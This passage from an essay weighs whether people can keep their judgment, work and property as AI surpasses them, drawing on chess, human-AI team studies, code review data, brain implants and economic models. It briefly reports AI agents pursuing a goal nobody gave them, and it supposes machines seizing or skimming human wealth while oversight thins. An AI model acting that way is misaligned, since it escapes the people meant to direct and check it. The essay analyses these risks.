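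Of these measures, asking for explanations has the most direct evidence that it helps people learn while they use AI. It works only if the explanations are honest, or if the user can find out when they aren't. A programmer can run the code and see whether it does what the assistant said. But the people in the persuasion experiments felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. An architect who asked a superintelligent adviser why she should turn down a commission would get a fluent answer full of facts, and she might be able to test it only by asking the adviser another question.

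## Can a person, augmented or not, still add anything?

Even if the architect keeps her judgment and can still tell a good building from a bad one, her involvement might make the result worse. If she and a machine together design better buildings than the machine does alone, clients have a reason to hire her, and she gives up little by staying independent. If the machine does as well without her, either she loses work or her clients accept buildings that are worse, finished later or more expensive.

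Nobody can run this comparison with a superintelligence yet. But people have worked for decades with machines that beat them at particular tasks, and chess players have some of the longest experience.

### What happened in chess

The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov then promoted a kind of chess in which each player consults a program but chooses the moves. Later "freestyle" tournaments also allowed teams. People with time to think could still beat the machines. In 2005 Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who promoted freestyle chess, played Hydra, the most powerful chess supercomputer of the day, over many months. He won two games and drew a third.

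*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge moves played from 2005 to 2008 by freestyle teams and by programs without people. Of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices, 85 were by teams. When the study ranked performances by the average size of their mistakes, teams took just under an even share of the top places. Agreement with Stockfish may overstate how well the teams played, since people who consult several programs will tend to choose moves that programs in general rate highly. So even in these years, having a person involved probably gave only a small advantage.

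The human contribution then seems to have shrunk further. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use any program they like. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, explains how he used to beat opponents who had the same programs as he did. In one game he reached a position from a well-known opening book. Programs of the time favoured the book's move because it left White a pawn ahead, though Black could still hold a draw. Edwards found another move that led to a winning endgame, which was too far ahead for the programs to detect.

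Edwards (2023) writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that programs based on neural networks have since made such discoveries much rarer. In a 1996 tournament, he won nine more games than he lost. In the world final, the margin was two, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. In another game, he planned to slowly force his opponent's pawn down the board, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, enough for a player to claim a draw. He gave up the plan, and the game was still a draw. Slashdot reports that 119 of the 136 games in the championship were draws.

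These draws don't prove that people add nothing. If near-perfect chess usually ends in a draw, neither a person nor a better program can add much when both players already have strong programs. In the forum discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a formerly highly ranked player says that people still find mistakes in opening books and compare the advice of several programs. A magazine article from the ICCF, the game's international federation, argues that the programs cancel out, so the stronger human still wins. That may have been true of weaker programs, but it is hard to reconcile with so many draws. Edwards has blamed poor results by Russian players on sanctions that kept them from powerful computers, which suggests that hardware now matters a great deal.

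A fair test in chess would match a person working with a program against the same program alone, with equal hardware and time. Even that test would leave out the part of the architect's work she most wants to keep, which is deciding what a good result would be. Chess players don't have to decide this, because they all want checkmate.

### Experiments with people, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Its authors screened 5,126 papers and found 106 suitable experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 comparisons. To combine accuracy scores, error rates and other measures, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary.

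| What they compared | Average difference in the team's performance |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks of creating something | +0.19, which could be chance |
| The same, where people did better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI did better alone | −0.54 |

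People usually did better with AI than without it, but the team usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In one set of experiments, people got the same kind of AI help with different tasks. When sorting photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, and together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%, and together they reached 69%.

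Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. The people who judged the birds could apparently tell when the AI was wrong, while those who judged the reviews too often overruled it when it was right. The review judges could have scored 73% by accepting all the AI's answers, without contributing anything themselves.

A superintelligence would nearly always do better alone, so most future teams would resemble the hotel reviewers. The usual proposals for improving such teams, showing people the AI's confidence in its answer or an explanation of it, made no significant difference on average.

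The results are less discouraging for creative work. Teams did significantly better on creative tasks than on choosing between set options, though only 34 of the comparisons involved creative work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person can supply the idea and leave the machine to fill in the routine parts. But in more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, and their positive average result could easily be due to chance.

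*Cyborgism*, a proposal for AI safety research, recommends a similar division of labour. A language model produces many possible continuations of a text, and a person discards some and steers the rest towards what she wants. The proposal assumes that models are poor at pursuing a goal, staying coherent over a long piece of work and staying grounded in reality, so people supply these abilities. That described the models of the time fairly well. By July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents were pursuing a goal together for days, though nobody had given them that goal. A person can therefore no longer count on being needed to keep a machine on task.

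The meta-analysis is mainly of historical interest, because most of its experiments used systems far weaker than today's. They also used tasks with a measurable right answer or a score for quality. The researchers excluded tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, and did not test whether people were better at deciding what they themselves wanted.

### What stronger AI did to programmers' work

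More recent evidence comes from software companies, where people direct AI systems that write most of the code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company set his engineers a goal of doubling their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

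By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Active developers were producing an average of 44.3 a month, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two other methods, which average over all the months since a developer started using AI, gave about 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly distinguishable from chance. The researchers think those methods understate the effect because it grows with use.

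The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests the developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The study can't show how valuable the extra code was.

It also doesn't compare these developers with AI working alone, so it can't show whether they improved the AI's work. But it does show that review became the bottleneck. The company's total output of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end, and they continued to approve about half without comment.

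If the missing human reviews would have caught many serious mistakes, the company would probably have had to undo more of its changes. Instead, the share it undid fell slightly. Perhaps human reviewers had been adding little, or AI reviewers now caught the same mistakes. But some damage takes longer to appear. Code can work well for a year and still be too hard to understand to change safely, and He and colleagues did not measure that.

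Open-source AI projects show a less dramatic version of the same change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations and measures how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request. The rate stayed at about 80% for work without traces of AI. For work with such traces, it was typically about eight percentage points lower, though weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. Among "fleet operators", who appear to run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The tools that run such agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so AI can't be the whole explanation for their low rate.

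### The bottleneck

The reviewers' problem follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose designing a building takes 1,000 hours of work, and 5% of it, or 50 hours, needs the architect. A machine does the other 95% a thousand times faster than before. Gwern's formula for the cost of human checking gives the speed of the whole job:

1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95/1,000) ≈ 20

The machine now finishes its part in 57 minutes, but the architect still needs her 50 hours. If she worked twice as fast, the whole job would go about 39 times faster than it originally did. A rival firm that leaves its architect out gets the full thousandfold speedup.

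| Who does the work | Her time | Machine's time | Speed of the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does 5%, the machine the rest | 50 hours | 57 minutes | about 20 times |
| The same, but she works twice as fast | 25 hours | 57 minutes | about 39 times |
| She does only one hour of the work | 1 hour | 1 hour | about 500 times |
| The machine does everything | None | 1 hour | 1,000 times |

She would have to work nearly 50 times faster to reach even half the rival's speed while keeping her 5%. This is the strongest argument that independence will put people at a serious disadvantage. It applies even if she is good at her job, as long as she is slow at a part that the rival has found a way to do without.

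The table also shows an easier way to keep up: the architect could do less of the work and choose carefully which parts to keep. Setting a building's aims and accepting or rejecting the result may take very little time, yet these may be what makes the work hers. A patient spends a few minutes deciding whether to have an operation that takes her surgeon six hours, and the decision is still hers. If the architect can say what the building is for in half an hour and judge the finished design in another half hour, she works at half the rival's speed and still controls the building's aims.

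That depends on how much she can judge in half an hour. She will often find out what she wants by drawing it, and learn that a staircase is wrong only after walking through the plan in her mind. If she skips this, she may approve designs without comment, as the programmers' reviewers did. An hour is enough only for someone who already knows what she wants and can see whether she has got it.

There is also a commercial problem with the reply. Someone who only states the aims and accepts the result is doing what clients have always done. The client could spend that hour himself and save her fee. He would then be using the machine as his own tool, and his independence would be greater, but hers would depend on finding another way to live. (The section "Can people who no longer compete keep an income and property?" covers who would still pay for human work.)

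The difference in speed will often matter less than the table suggests. If a building takes two years from commission to completion, including the wait for planning approval and for concrete to set, 50 hours is a small delay. A client who liked her buildings might not mind. The delay matters much more where the machine's output is the whole product, as in software or finance, and where a rival can use the time saved to do fifty jobs instead of one.

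The calculation also assumes that both firms produce equally good buildings. If her 50 hours make the building better, some clients will pay for them. If they make it worse, as people's involvement did with the fake hotel reviews, she is asking clients to pay more and wait longer for a worse building, and she would have to find clients who care that a person designed it.

### Whether people could think faster

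Augmentation is supposed to remove the bottleneck by making the person's part faster. How much it could help depends on what slows her down. Musk has said that people have a "bandwidth problem" because they can't communicate quickly enough through their fingers, and that Neuralink exists to fix it.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second, and they argue that our fingers are not what limits it. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. They count only differences that matter to the task, so how hard a typist hits the keys doesn't count. A very fast typist hits ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries about one bit, so she produces about 10 bits per second.

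They then looked for tasks in which muscles play little part. Champions who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspect and memorise it. One record holder inspected his cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits per second. Someone who memorised a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second. The light-sensitive cone cells in a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and the brain discards nearly all of them.

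Ten bits per second is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. In an earlier experiment, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated an even lower rate, 3 to 4 bits per second, for the narrower ability to select and prioritise information. Their paper, *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, describes how they varied the uncertainty of a choice and how long people saw it.

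Critics say the estimate leaves too much out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told the New York Times (Zimmer, 2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, puts the rate needed to coordinate the body's joints at 465 bits per second. That is a good reason to want a fast connection for a robotic arm, but such a connection wouldn't help the architect compare floor plans. Sauerbrei himself found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Matt Angle of Paradromics, who has a commercial interest in faster connections, also accepts a limit below 50 bits per second across many tasks (Angle, *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*).

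A more serious doubt is that people may think faster than they act. All these measurements record what people do with their natural bodies, so they can't rule out faster planning in the head. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) leaves this open but gives reasons to expect no enormous gain. Someone turning a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices a second, and trained muscles, reflexes and the cube's mechanism do the rest. An implant could carry out her choices sooner and more reliably, but she would still have to make each one first.

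The same point applies to the four hundred floor plans that a fast connection might deliver in a second. The architect needs fewer than nine bits to tell the computer which one she prefers, because 2⁹ is 512. She can send them in about a second by typing a number, but finding out which plan she prefers takes her the afternoon.

The low rate threatens her productivity more than her control. Some of the most important decisions people make are answers to yes-or-no questions, and she can refuse a design with one bit, although she needs far more information than that to know when to refuse.

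Supporters of brain–computer interfaces want to use them for that too. *Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026) argues that people's ability to direct AI isn't growing with its capabilities, and that outside controls will hold for only a few years. An interface could let a machine learn people's values and intentions directly from their brains, so they wouldn't have to spell everything out. If this worked, the architect might need much less than 50 hours to convey what she wanted.

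Jiang explains that a brain signal may reveal a word that someone considers and then rejects, or a movement she prepares and then cancels. The machine can predict what she might do, but the signal becomes her decision only when she recognises and confirms it. A machine that learned from the brain of Frankfurt's smoker might act on a craving she doesn't want to have. To prevent this, she would have to check what it had learned, which would again take time.

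### What implants have achieved

Implants have so far restored abilities that people had lost. The review *Signal Generation, Acquisition, and Processing in Brain Machine Interfaces* gives rates of up to 0.5 bits per second for typical systems that read signals through the scalp, and under 3 bits per second for commercial implants. Zheng and Meister describe an implant that turned a paralysed person's imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, which they put at 1.5 bits per second. Another implant decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the speed of Zheng and Meister's fast typist.

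Neuralink has done better with cursors. In 2024 it reported that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second on a test of selecting targets on a screen, while its engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. This is the company's own figure, but it is a remarkable result for a man who can't move his hands.

None of these results shows a healthy person thinking, learning or designing faster. Altman's company, Merge Labs, hopes to go beyond medicine, but at its launch in January 2026 it described itself as a research laboratory with a long-term aim and offered no measured results in people. Zheng and Meister suggest, half joking, that Musk could use a telephone instead of an implant. A telephone could give a healthy person most of the same connection, so a surgeon would also have to justify operating on that person's brain.

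Implants that write to the brain might one day help people learn faster. Jiang thinks stimulation could speed up training but doubts that anyone could upload a physical skill. A pianist's skill depends on the shape of her hands, the strength of her muscles and years of correcting mistakes, so another person would need a lot of practice to use a copy of her brain activity. Jiang doesn't address whether factual knowledge could be uploaded. Such knowledge may be more useful to the architect, though a computer already gives her facts faster than she can read them.

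### Embryo selection and brain emulation

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can have several embryos tested and choose the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. The expected gain depends on how many embryos they have and how well the genetic score predicts IQ. Since about half of the genetic variation lies between siblings, a simple estimate is

gain = 15 × *m* × √(*v*/2)

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, *m* is how far the best of several random draws usually lies above the average, and *v* is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. For ten embryos, *m* is about 1.54. If the score explains 5%, the parents can expect a gain of about 3.6 points over an average embryo of theirs. Twenty embryos would raise this only to about 4.4. A much better score, one that explained 20%, would give about 7 points with ten embryos.

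Karavani, Zuk and colleagues estimated the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). Companies that sell screening have since claimed more, and genetic scores have probably improved. But even a gain of 7 points is well within the ordinary differences between siblings, and a child could easily turn out less able than a sibling with a lower genetic score. Parents would also have to wait about twenty years for the child to become an adult able to compete.

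Brain emulation is the only form of augmentation here that could remove the bottleneck completely. If a computer could run the architect's mind a thousand times faster, her 50 hours would take three minutes, and she would match her rival. This assumes the emulation would still be her, which is disputed (see the section on augmentation).

Researchers are a very long way from emulating a human brain. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but they still can't build a computer simulation that reproduces everything the worm does, even though it has only 302 neurons. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Zheng and Meister put the human brain at roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about two million times as many connections as the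 fly's. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes as the brain learns.

AI might speed up this research. But then machines good enough to make emulation possible would exist before the first emulated architect, and they would have already changed the profession by the time she entered it.

### How quickly the machines are improving

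METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that systems can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, called the system's "time horizon." GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

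METR's January 2026 report, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. Later estimates by other organisations are nearer four months. In March, METR corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent systems by up to a fifth. METR also says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so this chart doesn't reliably show the newest systems' progress.

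The measure also has limits that testing on longer tasks would not fix. A system with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the 12-hour tasks, so anyone relying on it needs a way to catch the failures. The tasks come mostly from software and similar work, where success is fairly easy to tell from failure. Results on them are little help in predicting how well a system would design a school that children will like. A person may continue to add the most where nobody can define success in advance.

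Still, human augmentation is far slower. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would double about five times between the day parents chose an embryo and the child's first birthday, making it 32 times as long. Choosing the embryo would have given the child perhaps a few extra IQ points, which a one-year-old couldn't yet use. In Zheng and Meister's survey, people performed at much the same rate in laboratory experiments from the 1950s as in recent video game tournaments.

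The difference in pace would matter inside a merged system too. A reply to Musk in The Conversation argued that people might be useful to such a system at first, for example in making decisions that depend on context, but that there would be less and less reason to include them as the machine half improved. That follows if the purpose of the merger is performance, as it probably would be for an employer who paid for the implant. But a merger meant to have the machine pursue a particular person's aims would still need her, however slow she was, because without her there would be no aims of hers to pursue.

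## Can people who no longer compete keep an income and property?

The architect could keep her judgment and still run out of money. If machines design buildings better and far faster than she does, she will have to live on whatever her work still earns, what she owns, or what the government pays her. The third premise of the tool argument, that she can limit her use of AI without ruin, holds only if these sources together give her enough to live on.

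### Why gains from trade don't guarantee a living wage

A common reassurance is based on comparative advantage, an idea the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one can't do everything at once. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, since typing would take time away from surgery. A superintelligence might leave some work to people for the same reason.

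Suppose an AI can check a drawing for $0.10 in computing costs, and the architect can check ten drawings an hour. A client who cares only about the result won't pay her more than $0.10 a drawing, so she can charge at most $1 an hour. If she charges $0.09, the client saves a cent on each drawing, the AI is free for other work, and she earns 90 cents an hour she wouldn't otherwise have. Everyone gains, as Ricardo's argument predicts. But if her food and rent cost $40 a day, she couldn't cover them even by working all 24 hours, which would earn her only $21.60.

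She might not get even the 90 cents. Minimum wage laws in most rich countries forbid employers to pay so little. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested, in a 2026 interview with two economists, that firms would organise production around machines that think thousands of times faster than people. Fitting a person into that process could then cost a firm more than she saves it. One of the economists, Philip Trammell, agreed that a person doing a tenth of a job might lower the quality or speed of the whole product.

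The $1 limit follows from a more general rule. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all useful work and that computing power keeps growing. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, concludes that no wage can then stay above this level:

highest wage = computing needed to replace an hour of the person's work × price of that computing

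The limit rises when computing gets more expensive and falls when programmers find ways to do the same work with less of it. Patel points out that an H100, a chip widely used for AI, costs more to rent than it did three years ago because better models have made it more useful. If the price of computing rose by half but each drawing needed a tenth as much computing, the architect's limit would fall from $1 an hour to 15 cents.

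Comparative advantage doesn't reserve any essential field for people either. Restrepo argues that an economy can keep growing only if it does more and more of certain kinds of work, such as producing food and energy. If only people could grow food, the number of people would limit the supply, so machines will do that work too. People may keep work that the economy doesn't need more of in order to grow, such as arts and crafts, but there too they can't charge more than machines would cost, because their customers would switch.

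### When wages hold up

Before machines can do everything, automation can raise wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do the simpler tasks first, then harder ones. Most products require a combination of tasks, so when machines make some tasks cheap, the tasks that only people can do become more valuable.

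This stops once machines can do so many tasks that there are more people than the remaining tasks need. Some of those people must then compete with machines directly. Suppose there are *K* units of capital and *L* workers, and one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker. Workers lose their special value when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

*K* ÷ (*K* + *L*)

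With three units of capital for each worker, that share is 75%. The table applies Korinek and Suh's equations to this case. The starting values are invented, and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of one half).

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
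| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 60% | 3.57 | 2.04 | 57% |
| 70% | 3.95 | 1.40 | 36% |
| 75% or more | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |

Output never falls as automation spreads, but the wage more than doubles and then drops back to where it began. Saving can postpone the drop. If firms had nine units of capital per worker by the time machines could do 75% of tasks, the wage would be 4 instead of 1. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 1 no matter how much capital firms have.

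Wages can therefore keep rising if enough tasks always remain too hard for machines and people build up capital fast enough. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of tasks in each period, and wages grow about as they have over the past century. In two other scenarios, machines can do every task within 20 years and within five years respectively, and wages collapse while output grows about ten times faster than under business as usual. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the model, links those timelines to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimates of when AI will match people at all work.

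In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates office work, but many harder tasks remain. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated. An architect who was fifty when her wage fell might be too old to benefit from the recovery.

Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but that society would give up a growing share of its potential output. They also find that scarce minerals or other fixed resources could worsen the fall in wages.

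Restrepo is more hopeful about people's combined wages. He argues that they would be at least as high once AI can do all work as they were before AI. A group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they always had. A competitive economy already puts people where they add most, so they must be adding at least that much outside the zone. This can be true even if wages collapse. In the table, the wage with full automation is the same as with no machines, but less than half of what workers earned when machines could do half the tasks.

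The argument also assumes that only labour and computing are scarce. A zone without AI would need farmland, and machine-run companies might outbid it. Restrepo accepts this but replies that total income from wages and land would still rise, and that people own the land. That helps landowners, but the architect's rent may rise faster than her pay.

Even if wages didn't fall, they would become a tiny share of income. By estimates Restrepo cites, a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform at most about 8 × 10²⁷. If the world's computers reached 10³⁰, people's work would be worth less than 1% of total income. Today's computers perform about 10²¹, so that level is a long way off.

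AI's measured effects on jobs are still small. Alex Imas, Patel's other guest and an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, said that analysts at Yale had found almost no sign of AI affecting employment across the economy. The clearest sign is a relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated it at 13% in August 2025 and at 16% in a later version of their study.

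Imas is more worried about a slow loss of good jobs than a sudden one. Automatic switching replaced telephone operators between 1920 and 1940, and many of them moved into work that paid less. A slow loss like that may never look enough like an emergency to make governments act.

### Work that people value because a person does it

The $1 limit doesn't apply if clients want a human architect, because a machine can't supply that at any price. Imas calls such work the relational sector. It includes jobs in which machines do nearly everything, such as that of a doctor who only explains the diagnosis and comforts the patient. Korinek and Suh add "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which a society might choose to keep human. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even once machines could do everything.

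Imas and his colleagues tested this preference by asking people how much of their own money they would pay for an art print. People would pay much more for a one-of-a-kind print if a person had made it than if an AI had. When they heard that there were 500 copies, they would pay much less for the human-made print, but the same amount for the AI print. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. If so, the architect could charge extra for a family's house, but probably not for a block of identical flats.

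Restrepo doubts that the preference for human work would last. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and matches the best human therapists, and asks who would still insist on a human. He also asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a better machine for the sake of "the human touch". The child example is convincing, because parents mainly want the child to recover. His argument is weaker for a wedding speech or a family home, where much of the pleasure can come from knowing who made it.

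Trammell raises a different doubt by imagining a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict what people would buy once machines had made everything cheap. The Mongolian might have expected them to tire of horses, yogurt and tents and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Trammell expects this to happen again, though he admits it could go either way.

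People who work for one another also spend some of their pay on machine-made goods, and that money goes to the machines' owners. Suppose they spend 40% of their income this way and 60% on one another. Each $100 that owners spend on human work then creates $250 of income in total before it has all returned to the owners. If people spent only 10% on one another, it would create about $111. The architect's income would therefore depend on how much owners, or people with money from the government, wanted to spend on human work. Having many such clients would keep any one of them from dominating her, but with only a few she would depend on each of them, much as a court painter depended on a patron.

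### Living on capital

People who own enough may not need wages. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past in claiming that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Extra tools were of little use without extra workers, so as the rich built up capital, its returns fell and wages rose. But if robots can use the tools, building up capital no longer has this effect, and nearly all income eventually goes to owners.

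Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that everyone would permanently keep their present share of the world's wealth, because equally good AI advisers would earn everyone the same return. That is true only if everyone also saves at the same rate.

Suppose the architect has $1 million, her wealth returns 20% a year, the economy also grows 20% a year, and she spends 2% of her wealth each year. Her wealth then grows 18% a year, so her share of the economy shrinks by about 1.7% a year and halves in about 41 years.

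| Share of wealth spent each year | Growth of her wealth | Time for her share to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | Never |
| 2% | 18% | 41 years |
| 5% | 15% | 16 years |
| 10% | 10% | 8 years |

After 41 years she would have about $885 million and spend nearly $18 million a year, up from $20,000 at the start. Her share falls only because other owners reinvest almost everything. If they all spent 2% a year too, the economy would grow at 18% a year, as her wealth does, and her share would stay the same.

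Trammell and Patel expect some owners to save much more than others and end up with nearly everything. They also expect the rich to earn higher returns, partly because the fastest-growing companies are often closed to ordinary investors. The share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If the architect earned 17% and spent 2%, her share would halve in 16 years.

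Halving her share matters little for goods that machines can make in any quantity, but it matters more for land. If land prices rise with the economy, her fortune will buy only half as much land after 41 years, though it will buy far more of everything else. Owning her home protects her from rising rents but not from taxes. If a property tax takes $2,000 of the $20,000 she spends in the first year and rises with the price of land, it will take a fifth of her spending after 41 years.

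Land scarcity may be a distant problem. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, and they see few signs that this share is rising. They expect the extremely rich to bid for the most beautiful beaches and ignore ordinary houses in Kansas City. Land would become scarce for everyone only much later, if solar panels and robot factories began to fill the world.

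Political influence could shrink sooner, because much of it goes to whoever spends most. If campaign budgets grew with the economy, a donor who can pay for 1% of a campaign today could pay for only 0.5% in 41 years. Her vote would still count as much as anyone else's, as long as elections decided who governed.

### Whether the law would protect owners

People can live on capital only if others respect their property. Robin Hanson assumed in *The Age of Em* that uploaded minds would mostly do this, and he has long argued that people should rely on shared law more than on machines' goodwill. Younger people could easily overpower retired people and take their savings, but they don't, partly because the same laws protect their own savings. Machines that lent to one another and signed contracts would also need property law. If one law covered both machines and people, a machine that seized the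 architect's shares would give other machines reason to fear for their own property.

For this to work, courts must be able to punish machines. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that an AI can copy itself, merge with others or vanish, so a court may not know which one to penalise. They propose a company that people own and AIs run, with a secure digital certificate for every action it takes. The company would hold the money and computing power that its AIs need to pursue their goals. If it had to pay damages, those AIs would have less to work with, so they would have a reason to obey the law even if they didn't care about it.

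But damages deter a machine only while a court can collect them. Machines could also protect one another's property but not people's. European settlers in North America had courts and contracts while they took land from Native Americans, often in breach of treaties. This did not endanger the settlers' own property, because everyone knew whom the law protected. People and machines would be just as easy to tell apart. Hanson's argument is stronger if people and machines own shares in the same companies, since it would then be hard to rob one group without harming the other.

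In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) doubts that people could live off a competitive AI economy for long, even if they owned all its capital at the start. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Millidge compares these owners to the landowning aristocrats who lost power in the industrial revolution, though the aristocrats lost it to other human owners.

A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* adds that aristocrats didn't act as a single class. Many of them gained personally from industrial reforms, and some became industrialists. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* also uses the comparison to describe a peaceful future in which people share power with AI systems and nobody steals their wealth. The architect could prosper in such a world. But if people lost control of the courts, she would keep her property only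 with the machines' permission, and Pettit would not call her free.

She could also lose her wealth without anyone breaking the law. If she can't follow what her companies do, she has to trust the machines that run them. If those machines took 1% of her wealth a year in fees, her share of the economy would halve in about 27 years instead of 41. She could ask another AI to check them, but she would then have to trust that one too.

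### Whether states neglect people they don't need

The architect also needs a government that wants to protect her property. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine think ordinary people would lose this protection. Their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) argues, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that powerful organisations mostly invest in people who are useful to them. Companies offer laundry services and family leave because staff could leave, and governments build schools because educated people earn more and pay more tax. If AI did the work, both would have little reason to provide these things.

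Drago and Laine also use the comparison with oil states, and say a "resource curse" leads such governments to neglect their citizens. Their list includes Norway as well as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman.

Resource-rich countries have a mixed record. Torvik (2009) reports in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?* that they grew more slowly than others on average over four decades, but he finds the variation more interesting than the average. Nigeria and Venezuela did badly, while Norway and Botswana did well. The OECD's *To Benefit from Plenty* adds Chile, which prospered with vast copper deposits, and credits Norway's success to its policies and institutions. Orihuela (2017) writes in *Institutions and place* that scholars increasingly agree that results vary and that institutions are central, but often define institutions too narrowly.

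Norway's government played a large part in oil production, taxed the industry heavily and later set up a fund for the proceeds. Listhaug (2005), in *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, describes this as an attempt to bring the wealth under political control. The Economist (2026) reports that the government took ten times as much cash from the fund in 2025 as in 2008, though the 2025 withdrawal was a smaller share of the fund's value. If the fund kept earning more than 6% a year after inflation, it could support welfare long after the oil ran out. The Economist calls it complacent to count on this, partly because returns may fall unless AI greatly raises productivity.

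Norway shows that a government can get a great deal of money from sources other than its people's work and still look after them. But its example doesn't cover a state that no longer needs its people at all, because Norwegians still run the country's hospitals, staff its army and pay much of its tax.

The small Gulf monarchies are a closer comparison. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up the great majority of residents and do most of the work. Yet citizens get free health care and well-paid public jobs, while many of the foreign workers have few rights. These states therefore don't look after only the people whose work they need.

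This suggests that citizenship can protect people even when the state could get by without their labour. But Gulf rulers also want to keep their citizens loyal, because discontented citizens could overthrow them. A government with machines for police and soldiers would have less to fear. The resource states are therefore good evidence that people can keep an income without being needed for work, but weak evidence that they could keep it if they also lost the power to resist.

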